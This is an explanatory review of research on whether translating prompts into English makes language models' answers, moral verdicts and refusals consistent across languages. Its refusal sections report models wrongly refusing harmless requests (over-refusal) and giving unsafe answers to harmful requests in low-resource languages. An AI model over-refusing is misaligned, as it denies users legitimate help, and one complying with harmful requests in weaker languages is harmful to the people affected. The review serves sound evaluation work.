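In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) exchanged reasoning between languages to test whether a model's answers depend only on its reasoning. If they did, having the model reason in English might be enough, and translating the prompt would add little.

They used the MGSM mathematics problems and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The model first worked through each problem in the language of the prompt. The researchers then gave it the same problem in another language, along with its earlier reasoning, and asked for the final answer. This tests whether the language of the prompt affects the final answer when the reasoning is identical.

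| Language of the reasoning | English prompt | Swahili prompt | German prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 85% | 70% | 86% |
| Swahili | 33% | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| German | 84% | 83% | 68% | 85% |
| Chinese | 87% | 87% | 74% | 87% |

The quality of the reasoning affected accuracy far more than the language of the prompt. With the same Swahili reasoning, the model answered 33% of the problems correctly when the prompt was in English and 26% when it was in Swahili. With English reasoning, which was better, those figures rose to 86% and 85%.

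The German results are harder to explain. With the same English reasoning, accuracy was 16 points lower on German prompts than on English ones, although the model is surely better at German than at Swahili. It may have written its final answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. If so, part of the apparent effect of the prompt's language comes from how the model presents its answers.

The experiment tested one model and only on mathematics, so it is indirect evidence about factual answers. But it suggests that answers can differ between languages even when a model reasons in the same way. Pre-translation removes that source of disagreement by making the prompt English too, as long as the model no longer has access to the original question.

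### Training a model to agree

Further training can also bring a model's answers closer together across languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency by comparing answering a question directly with translating it into another language, answering in that language and translating the answer back. A perfectly consistent model would give each possible answer the same probability either way, and the training pushes a model toward that result.

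Suppose that the original model answers a Swahili question $x$ with answer $y$ with probability $\rho(y\mid x)$, and that the probability is $r(y\mid x)$ when the question goes through English and back. The training target is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \rho(y\mid x)\,r(y\mid x)^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight the English route receives. English questions have a similar target that uses the Swahili route. If both weights are 1 and the translations are perfect, the two targets are identical.

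For example, suppose a model asked in Swahili for the capital of Italy gives Rome a probability of 40%, Milan 45% and Turin 15%. Asked in English, it gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. Multiplying each city's two probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives Rome about 92%. The language in which the model is more confident has more influence, which usually helps because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. However, if the model were confidently wrong in English, training would carry the mistake over into Swahili.

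The researchers trained nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training required the same questions and candidate answers in both languages, but not the correct answers. The table shows the changes for the largest model in each family and for Aya after training on English and one other language at a time. BMLAMA tests factual knowledge, and MMMLU consists of four-option exam questions.

| Model | Facts: consistency | Facts: non-English accuracy | Exams: consistency | Exams: non-English accuracy |
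|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +15.4 | +14.2 | +12.6 | +8.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | +16.7 | +17.0 | +7.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.2 | +14.5 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +12.3 | +12.2 | +5.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +15.7 | +17.6 | +12.1 | +3.0 |

The training study's gains of 12 to 17 points on factual questions are not comparable with the adjusted gains of 4.3 and 6.0 points from changing the language at the time of answering, because the training study did not adjust for accuracy, which rose by about as much as consistency did. The fairer comparison is with the unadjusted rises of 21 and 24 points in the study by Diskind and colleagues. Even these are on a different scale, because the training study uses RankC, which compares whole rankings of candidate answers instead of counting matches. The models and questions also differ, so the two studies cannot show which approach has the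 larger effect.

The exam results are better evidence that training affects consistency directly. Aya's consistency rose by 5.3 points, although its accuracy barely changed in English or the other languages. After training on 390 microeconomics questions, Qwen2.5-14B also became about 11 points more consistent on other subjects, including anatomy and mathematics.

Training can also make a model more consistent but less accurate. When the researchers trained a model on English and Swahili exam questions with equal weights, consistency rose from 49.4 to 59.2, but English accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Weights that pulled the English answers toward the Swahili ones raised consistency slightly more, to 59.5, but cut English accuracy by 11.7 points. The opposite weights raised consistency the least, to 56.6, but produced the best accuracy. Swahili accuracy improved by 4.2 points, and English accuracy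 stayed about the same.

#### Translation and training on the same models

*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) tests both translation and training on the same models, but for mathematics rather than factual questions. The training method starts with 1,000 English problems. The model translates them into other languages and answers each version many times. It receives a higher reward for answers that appear more often across all the languages. The training does not use the correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on MGSM, including the English problems.

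| Model | Direct prompting | Translated into English | Trained on English reasoning | Trained for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33.1% | 33.4% | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.2% | 46.4% | 55.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.2% | 57.6% | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Training for consistency improved accuracy far more than translation did, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it also made answers more consistent across languages. But most of the accuracy gain probably comes from practice at reasoning. Ordinary training on English reasoning, with no reward for agreement, did nearly as well in the largest model. Its answers were about three times as long, and much of its benefit came from reasoning in English before answering in the user's language.

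## Whether translation makes moral judgments agree

Factual questions usually have one right answer, but people who speak different languages may judge the same conduct differently. Translating moral questions into English could therefore make a model's verdicts more consistent across languages while giving some users verdicts that most speakers of their language would reject.

Models' moral verdicts change with the language of the prompt. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, gave four dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B Chat in English and in machine translations into languages such as Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. Each model had to say whether a person should take some action, or that it couldn't decide. The researchers then added a moral policy for the model to follow, such as putting loyalty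 to a friend above objectivity in scientific publishing. Each policy settled the dilemma, so they could score the answers. GPT-4 followed the policies best and Llama worst, and results were poorest in Hindi and Swahili.

A model that ignores a policy in Hindi may have misunderstood it, or it may favor one side of the dilemma in that language. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a bias, because the failures depended on the dilemma. Pre-translation should help with misunderstandings, but it only replaces a bias in Hindi with whatever bias the model has in English. The study used four dilemmas, and newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested.

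### Agreement between languages and agreement with speakers

A model's verdicts can agree across languages without agreeing with the people who speak those languages. Suppose most English speakers and most Hindi speakers reach different verdicts on 20 of 100 dilemmas. Three imaginary models match the English-speaking majority on every dilemma when asked in English, but their answers differ in Hindi.

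| Verdicts when asked in Hindi | Cross-lingual consistency | Match with Hindi speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The same as in English | 100% | 80% |
| Those of the Hindi-speaking majority | 80% | 100% |
| The same as in English, except for 20 mistakes where both groups agree | 80% | 60% |

With perfect translation into English, all three models would give the same verdicts in Hindi as in English. Consistency would rise by 20 points for both the model that had adapted to Hindi speakers and the model that had made mistakes. But the adapted model would match Hindi speakers on 20 fewer dilemmas, while the mistaken one would match them on 20 more. Readers therefore cannot tell from consistency scores alone whether translation moved a model's verdicts closer to those of Hindi speakers or further away.

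Giving everyone the same verdict also limits how well a model can match both groups. If the majorities disagree on a share $d$ of yes-or-no dilemmas, the model matches only one group on each of those, so its average match with the two groups is at most $1-d/2$, or 90% in the example.

### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, asked whether a model's moral verdicts change because of the language it reads a dilemma in or the language it reasons in. In one of their examples, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

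The researchers used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have acted wrongly, and 1,048 from CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark. They rewrote the CMoralEval dilemmas as first-person stories in the style of the Reddit posts. Language models then translated each set into the other language. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of English or Chinese text with English or Chinese reasoning. The researchers set the reasoning language by telling each model that it was a native speaker who thinks only in that language. They ran every model at a temperature of zero.

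Let $Y(d,r)$ be the share of dilemmas in which a model decides that the writer acted wrongly, where $d$ is the language of the dilemma and $r$ the language of the reasoning. The effect of the dilemma's language is the average change in that share when only $d$ changes, ignoring its direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{dilemma}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(\text{zh},\text{en})-Y(\text{en},\text{en})|+|Y(\text{zh},\text{zh})-Y(\text{en},\text{zh})|\Big).$$

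The effect of the reasoning language is calculated the same way, but with $r$ changing instead. The table gives averages over the nine models. The shares of flipped verdicts and the shifts in the last row are calculated from the published results for each model.

| What changes | Shift in overall rate, Reddit | Shift in overall rate, Chinese-origin | Verdicts flipped, Reddit | Verdicts flipped, Chinese-origin |
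|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the dilemma | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 18% | 16% |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points | 18% | 13% |
| Both | 8.9 points | 6.4 points | 21% | 18% |

Changing the reasoning language shifted the overall rates about twice as much as changing the dilemma's language did. But it flipped no more individual verdicts on the Reddit set, and fewer on the Chinese-origin set. Cross-lingual consistency depends on individual verdicts, so the dilemma's language affects it at least as much as the reasoning language does.

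The overall rate of fault verdicts can stay similar while many individual verdicts flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Claude found the writer at fault in 42.7% of the Reddit dilemmas when everything was in English and 44.8% when everything was in Chinese, a difference of 2.1 points, but 15.6% of its verdicts flipped. Out of every 100 dilemmas, Claude must have become harsher in Chinese on about nine and more lenient on about seven.

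When only the reasoning language changed, the flips mostly went one way. On the Reddit set, 68% of them were from "acted wrongly" in English to "acted reasonably" in Chinese. The overall flip rate in that analysis was 19.3%, so this imbalance would lower the share of "acted wrongly" judgments by about 7 points. Flips caused by the dilemma's language were more evenly split between the two directions and largely cancelled out.

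Some of the published rates for the mixed-language conditions look wrong. On English Reddit posts, for example, Grok's rate is 34.4% with English reasoning and 53.6% with Chinese reasoning. Only 12% of its verdicts reportedly flipped, which could change the rate by at most 12 points. The researchers excluded invalid answers, but that probably explains only part of the gap. When they repeated the Reddit experiment with translations from Google, changing the reasoning language shifted Grok's rate by only 2.8 points. Across the models that completed the repeat, the average shifts were close to the original averages, at 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the dilemma's language.

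#### Why the verdicts change

Li and colleagues estimated how much considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness affected each model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The main difference was that models were usually more lenient overall in Chinese, so many of the verdicts that flipped between languages may be borderline cases.

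Shorter reasoning may also contribute. Reasoning in Chinese used about a quarter as many characters as English, although each Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter. Lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations, but the study could not establish whether brevity caused the leniency. Some verdicts may flip for reasons unrelated to the choice of language, since even a paraphrase in the same language can change a model's answer.

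The size of the reasoning effect also depends on whether the models followed the instruction to reason in English about Chinese dilemmas. For the six that did so more than 90% of the time, the reasoning language moved the rates by 5.2 points and the dilemma's language by 3.5. The gap between the two effects is smaller here than in the headline figures.

### What this implies for pre-translation

Pre-translation normally changes both the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning, because a model given a dilemma in English will usually reason in English. Changing only one of them would leave most of the disagreement in place. When a model reasoned about both versions of a dilemma in the same language, either English or Chinese, its verdicts still differed on 16% to 18% of dilemmas, compared with 18% to 21% when both languages differed. Asking a model to reason in English about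 an untranslated dilemma is therefore unlikely to bring verdicts much closer together.

The Chinese-origin dilemmas come closest to a direct test of pre-translation, though this is an inference from the study's design, since Li and colleagues did not set out to test translation as a remedy. Having a model reason in Chinese about the original dilemma resembles direct prompting, while having it reason in English about the English translation resembles pre-translation. Qwen3-235B translated this set, so the English setup resembles self-translation when Qwen3-235B also gives the verdict.

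On this reading, switching from direct prompting to pre-translation would change about 18% of the verdicts that Chinese users receive. This ranges from 13.2% for GLM-4.6 to 27.2% for Ernie 4.5, and self-translation with Qwen3-235B would change 18.9%. In one dilemma from this set, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every controversial thread about a public figure to prevent arguments. A model approved of the deletions when given the dilemma in Chinese, citing the emphasis on a "clean cyberspace" in China's social media management, but condemned them as censorship when given the English translation. The researchers chose this case because the verdict changed so sharply, so it isn't typical.

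The real figures for pre-translation could be higher or lower. The prompts differed between conditions only in the sentence that set the reasoning language, and the rest appears to have been in English, whereas a Chinese user would write the whole prompt in Chinese. The dilemmas were also adapted from multiple-choice questions, and real users may describe their problems differently.

These figures measure how many verdicts translation would change, but not whether Chinese and English speakers would then receive the same verdicts. In this set, the English version of each dilemma is the translation, so agreement after translation is guaranteed if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. Real English speakers would describe the situation in their own words. A proper test would use dilemmas written independently in Chinese and English, and compare the verdict on each English version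 with the verdict on a translation of the Chinese one.

The Reddit set was translated in the opposite direction, from English into Chinese. Testing pre-translation on it would mean translating the Chinese versions back into English and comparing the verdicts with those on the original posts. The verdicts might differ, because the first translation changed some details. The researchers had asked for natural Chinese, with cultural adaptation where appropriate. In one post, YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, and a text message became a WeChat link. Some of the disagreement on this set may therefore come from these cultural changes.

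#### Asking the model to keep its standards

A developer who wants uniform verdicts could instead tell the model to apply the same standards in every language. Li and colleagues gave three models 30 dilemmas and told them to answer in Chinese but use exactly the same ethical principles as in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. With so few dilemmas, the changes for Qwen and Claude appear to be one verdict each. The instruction may help a little, but it did not remove the disagreement for any model.

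### Matching the people who speak each language

Researchers need judgments from speakers of each language to check whether a model's verdicts match those of local people. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used such judgments to test 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The dilemmas came from UniMoral, a set based on psychological theories and social media posts that *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) introduced. For each of six languages, the models judged 194 dilemmas, and the researchers compared their choices with the majority choice among people who had judged the dilemmas in that language.

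The scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 for each answer option combines precision (how often the model is right when it picks that option) with recall (how often the model picks that option when it is the correct answer). Weighted F1 averages these scores, weighting each option by how often it is the correct answer. With two equally common options, random guessing scores about 0.5, and always picking the same option scores about 0.33.

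| Language | Average of 13 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

Translating the Hindi dilemmas into English would not necessarily raise their score from 0.32 towards 0.75, because the two scores measure agreement with different people. The model's verdicts on the translated dilemmas would still be compared with those of Hindi speakers. A model that understood the English text but judged it by the standards of English speakers could still disagree with Hindi speakers.

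The dilemmas may also differ between languages. Farid and colleagues describe them as collected independently in each language. If so, the Hindi ones could be harder. But they also report how often a model's verdicts differ between languages, a comparison that makes sense only if the dilemmas match across languages.

Many of the low Hindi scores probably have little to do with morality. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less in Hindi, well below what guessing would achieve if the two options were about equally common. The researchers required answers in a strict format that a program could read, and in an example from another of their tests, the program could not extract a verdict from a model's Hindi reply. If such failures are common, translation might raise the Hindi score by making the replies readable to the program. That would be useful, but it would not show that the model had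 come closer to Hindi speakers' moral views. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such trouble, scored 0.79 in Hindi and 0.77 in English, so translation would help it little.

#### Chinese judgments after translation into English

Farid and colleagues make a more direct comparison, using dilemmas from CMoralEval, the benchmark that Li and colleagues also used. They translated 6,072 items from Chinese into English and four other languages with SeamlessM4T, a translation model from Meta, and wrote the instructions in the same language as the items. They scored every version against the original Chinese judgments, so comparing the Chinese and English scores shows whether external translation brings a model's judgments closer to those of Chinese annotators. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for each model.

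| Models | Original Chinese | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (three models) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 (four models) | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 (four models) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| All 13 models | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The models scored higher on average in English, but only because of two Gemma models. One scored 0.10 in Chinese and 0.71 in English, which again looks more like a problem with its answer format than with its moral judgment. Without those two, the average is about 0.03 higher in the original Chinese. Seven of the 13 models did better in Chinese, including all four Qwen models, whose developer is Chinese. So translation did not reliably move verdicts closer to or further from those of Chinese annotators.

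Most of the scores in both languages are also close to what guessing would achieve if right and wrong actions were about equally common. The models were fairly consistent, though, giving different verdicts in Chinese and English on only 18% of items. Li and colleagues' results imply almost the same figure for dilemmas from this benchmark, although they used other models and another translator. A model can therefore give the same verdict in two languages most of the time and still agree with the local annotators only slightly more often than guessing would.

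Li and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison with human verdicts. The Chinese annotators' judgments imply that the writer was at fault in 50% of the dilemmas. The nine models found fault in 29.7% on average when everything was in Chinese and 33.0% when everything was in English, and eight of the nine found fault more often in English. Translating the prompts into English first would therefore move the models' overall rate slightly closer to the human one, but their individual verdicts would not necessarily match more often. The human rate also partly reflects how the researchers selected the dilemmas and converted multiple-choice answers into yes-or-no verdicts.

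#### Whether direct prompting brings out local values

For moral questions, direct prompting is better than translation only if it makes a model judge more like speakers of the prompt's language. Farid and colleagues found little sign of this. They used UniMoral to check whether the moral values of the people who had judged each dilemma predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the values did. Concern for others' welfare, which psychologists often regard as widely shared, did not predict the choices in any of the six languages. The analysis had only 194 dilemmas per language, so it could easily have missed weak relationships.

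The models' explanations were also more alike than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall. In five of the six languages, the reasoning relied most on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In Hindi, it relied most on duties and rules. The researchers note that this fits earlier research on South Asian moral norms, but the model's verdicts scored only 0.34 against Hindi speakers' own judgments.

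## Whether translation makes refusals agree

A model's refusal rate may vary by language, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones. Pre-translation should bring its refusals closer to its English ones in both cases, but that helps users only if the model refuses the right requests in English. No published study seems to compare refusals of the same requests under direct prompting and pre-translation. The available studies compare a model's refusals in different languages, so the likely effect of translation has to be inferred.

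### Harmful requests

Some models decline harmful requests in English but answer the same requests in other languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often small open models gave unsafe answers, as judged by GPT-4o. The table shows its results for two models from 2024 on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench-x and MultiJail.

| Model and test | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
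|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 2.5% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 1.5% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

On AdvBench-x, Llama could behave the same way in English and Swahili on at most 53% of requests. A translator that recovered the English wording would bring the Swahili rate close to 1.5% and agreement close to 100%. But these requests, like the MGSM problems, were first written in English, which probably favors translation.

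Other models are weakest in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models on harmful requests in up to 60 languages, and on harmless requests with similar wording. The table shows results for six of the models on the first of two test sets.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
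|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

If pre-translation made each model behave as it does in English, Olmo and Llama would become more consistent across languages, but Olmo would become safer and Llama less safe. Qwen and GPT-OSS would hardly change. The translated requests also varied in wording, so language may not explain all of these differences. However, Olmo and Llama showed the same pattern on the second set.

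Some recent models already refuse so consistently across languages that translation could improve little, at least in widely spoken languages. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested four models on 190 harmful requests in nine configurations of English, Chinese and Spanish. When everything was in English, Mistral Small 4 refused 88.4% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash 95.8%, DeepSeek 97.4% and GPT-5.4-mini 99.5%. GPT-5.4-mini stayed between 97.4% and 99.5% in every configuration, so its decisions must have matched its English ones on at least 96.9% of requests. Mistral's rate fell as low as 73.7%, so translation could make more difference there. None of the prompts in the analysis was entirely in Chinese or Spanish, so the study does not test pre-translation. It also did not include low-resource languages, where refusals tend to be less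 consistent.

#### Fewer refusals and more unsafe answers

Zhou and colleagues caution that a lower refusal rate does not by itself show unsafe compliance, meaning usable help with the harmful request, because a model that doesn't refuse may have misunderstood the request or answered too vaguely to be useful. They therefore scored refusals and unsafe compliance separately. In one configuration, Gemini's refusal rate was 11.1 points lower than in English (84.7% against 95.8%), while its rate of unsafe answers was 8.4 points higher (11.6% against 3.2%), so the drop in refusals slightly overstated the rise in unsafe answers.

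The distinction matters more where models understand a language poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters summarize the goals of harmful requests. The models identified 99.2% of the goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Misunderstanding a harmful request gives some accidental protection, which translating it into English first would remove. A model that understands the request may refuse it, but may also give more capable help.

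Other models seem to detect that a request is harmful but still fail to decline it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared models' internal states with their replies in 23 languages. The internal states separated harmful from harmless requests far better than chance even in the weakest languages, although models declined harmful requests less reliably in those languages. Detecting that a request is harmful presumably takes less understanding than summarizing it. For these models, pre-translation might help because English wording triggers refusals more reliably, not because it improves the model's understanding of the request.

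### Harmless requests

When requests are harmless, higher agreement can leave users worse off. Suppose a model receives 200 harmless requests in English and wrongly refuses 20. When the same requests arrive in another language, it refuses 8 of those 20 with direct prompting and 18 with pre-translation, and answers all the others. Pre-translation raises agreement with the English decisions from 94% to 99%, but the model wrongly refuses 10 more requests.

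| | English | Direct prompting | Pre-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Share of requests answered | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| Decisions that differ from English | – | 12 | 2 |
| Agreement with English | – | 94% | 99% |

Agreement with English rises from 94% to 99%, but wrongful refusals more than double, so the change would look like an improvement if only cross-lingual consistency were reported.

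GPT-5.2 shows a similar pattern in practice. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, it refused neutral prompts about people 169 times in English and never in Swahili. Prompts about race or ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals. The researchers think the model was reacting to particular English words rather than to the meaning of the prompts, but they could not inspect its internal workings. If they are right, translating Swahili prompts into English would make the model refuse some that it answers in Swahili. Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language, so translation would not have caused any wrongful refusals.

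Models can also refuse more often in some other languages than in English. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals of ordinary medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English or German, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Pre-translation could slightly improve both agreement and helpfulness in this case. Three other models had almost nothing to gain, with overall refusal rates of 0.06% for GPT-5.4, 0.03% for o4-mini and zero for Gemini-3-Flash.

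#### Over-refusal in other languages

Whether a model over-refuses more in one language than in another depends on the model and the subject. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 2 models generally refused more harmless requests in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. It proposes that models become more cautious in languages where they have had little safety training. This explanation does not hold for every model, since GPT-5.2 was more cautious in English than in Swahili.

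As with accuracy, similar refusal rates can hide disagreements about individual requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests that seem risky, covering five topics with 200 requests per topic in each language. Without added legal context, the model refused an average of 16.8% of requests in French and 16.4% in German. If the requests were the same in both languages, it could have refused between about 2% and 33% of them in only one language.

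Cohere's *Command A* (2025) is one of the few developer reports that cover over-refusal in several languages. The company translated its English set of harmless requests, then had annotators refine each translation and add more natural requests. It reports that in Japanese, Chinese, German, Korean and Arabic, no competing model beat Command A on either safety or over-refusal without doing worse on the other. It calls the model competitive in the other languages.

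That claim compares Command A with other models, so it does not show that the model refuses equally often in each language. The requests also differ somewhat between languages, which makes the sets more realistic but less suitable for measuring agreement. In English, Command A refused 1.1% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a public benchmark, and 7.1% of those in Cohere's own harder set. Pre-translation might therefore lead to some wrongful refusals, but how many depends heavily on what users ask.

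People disagree about which requests are harmless. In the study by Neuwinger and colleagues, safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the 31.8% of "harmless" requests that GPT-OSS-20B refused may have deserved a refusal. The researchers also ran an automatic judge on OR-Bench, a widely used over-refusal benchmark, and it classified around 20% of the requests as harmful.

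Developers can also try to reduce unsafe answers in all languages through further training, but this can increase refusals of harmless requests too. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several small models on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. For Olmo-3-7B, unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. For Apertus-8B, unsafe answers fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. Both models' scores on school mathematics problems dropped.

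### How translation changes the way a request sounds

A literal translation can make a harmless request sound dangerous. In French, *bombe de peinture* means a can of spray paint and *jeter* means both "throw" and "throw away", so a clumsy translation might turn a question about where to dispose of an empty can into one about where to throw a paint bomb. A translation can also remove the reason to decline a request, for example by replacing a regional slur with the neutral name of a group.

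Translation can change whether a request is safe or unsafe, so reviewers for *AfriGuard* (2026) checked machine translations into African languages for such changes and corrected the text where necessary. A service that translates users' prompts as they arrive has no reviewer to catch these changes.

A model can refuse a request in one language and answer it in another, even when the meaning is the same. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), an automatic judge rated 99.7% of the translations of one set of adversarial requests as keeping their intent. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate for these requests was 41.1 percentage points higher in Bengali than in English, and 40.0 points higher in Hindi. Llama-3.1-8B's was 27.8 points higher in Bengali. Translating Bengali prompts into English first would therefore probably make these two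 models refuse fewer of these harmful requests. The study found a different pattern for direct harmful requests, so results for one kind of request may not apply to the other.

A language model asked to translate a prompt may refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues consider this likely when a model with strong safety training receives a harmful text. Zhou and colleagues found it rare in one test, where GPT-4o declined only one of 300 harmful requests it was asked to translate from English into Chinese. Self-translation therefore gives the model another point at which it can refuse, rightly or wrongly. A dedicated system such as Google Translate is less likely to refuse to translate.

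### Errors in labeling refusals

Most of these studies use a language model to decide whether a reply is a refusal, and its errors can depend on the language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the automatic judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. English refusals usually began with a phrase such as "I cannot", while Farsi refusals often came after an explanation or only suggested a legal alternative.

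Two automatic judges can also agree and still be wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had native speakers review 320 of a judge's labels in each of several Indian languages. Chance-corrected agreement between the speakers and the judge was 0.56 in Telugu and 0.85 to 0.91 in the other languages. Yet a second automatic judge had agreed with the first at 0.86 or better in every language, including Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so the judge may have had trouble with a few kinds of request rather than with Telugu in general.

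Models also often refuse in English when the request is in another language. *AnchorRep* (2026) cites this as one reason automatic judges were unreliable in its tests, and its researchers classified all 1,200 replies by hand. Cohere translated replies in some languages into English before judging them, depending on which approach had worked better in trials. Translation may help the judge, but it can also make a polite refusal harder to recognize.

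Empty and unfinished replies cause further errors. Zhou and colleagues treated a result as missing when Gemini returned no text, because counting it as an answer would have inflated two of their main differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points. Length limits cut off more replies in non-English scripts. This can make unsafe answers look less harmful, but it has little effect on refusal labels, since a model that refuses usually does so in the first few sentences.

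Refusals are easier to label than unsafe answers. In a check of 185 replies from Zhou and colleagues' study, one automatic judge matched the human labels on 182 replies for refusal and 178 for unsafe compliance, and the other matched them on 183 and 177. The check covered only harmful requests, so it does not measure how well the judges recognize wrongful refusals.

Labeling errors could make pre-translation look better than it is. Suppose a model declines the same 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and Farsi, but the judge misses 20 of the Farsi refusals. Measured agreement is 80%, although true agreement is 100%. With pre-translation, the model replies in English. If the judge reads those replies before they are translated back into Farsi and misses no refusals, measured agreement rises by 20 points, even though the model still declines the same requests.

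## What translation does to meaning and fluency

Pre-translation changes the prompt the model reads, and return translation changes the reply the user reads. In an invented example, a German user writes that a colleague, Frau Vogel, *hat mir auf der Bank das Du angeboten*, meaning that she invited him, while they were sitting on a bench, to call her *du*, the informal "you". He wants a message asking whether she can come on Friday instead because of the rain, and he asks whether "because of the rain" should be *wegen des Regens* or *wegen dem Regen*. The table shows what could go wrong.

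| Kind of loss | German prompt | Possible English version | Possible effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | *Frau Vogel* | Mrs. Bird | The message greets "Frau Bird" |
| Ambiguous word | *auf der Bank* (on the bench) | at the bank | The message mentions a meeting at a bank |
| Idiom | *das Du angeboten* | offered me the you | The model misses that the two are now on informal terms |
| Form of address | *du* | you | The message uses the formal *Sie* |
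| Question about German | *wegen des Regens* or *wegen dem Regen* | because of the rain or because of the rain | The model has nothing to compare |

A good translator avoids the first three mistakes. The last two are harder to avoid, because English has only one everyday "you" and both German phrases have the same English translation. The user needs to know that *des Regens* is the standard written form and *dem Regen* is common in speech, but the English prompt no longer contains the two forms. A translator could leave the German words in place or add a note, but then the prompt would no longer be entirely in English.

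*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested how well models preserve meaning by having them translate 200 English texts through eight sequences of other languages and back into English. Most of the texts depend on things like politeness, implied meaning or slang. Leading open models scored above 88 on sequences of high-resource languages but below 50 on low-resource ones. A score under 80 usually means that a person should check the translation.

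The test starts and ends in English, whereas pre-translation starts and ends in the user's language. Because the judge compares only the two English texts, it cannot detect that the German version in between used *Sie* where a friend would say *du*.

### The Preconsa question

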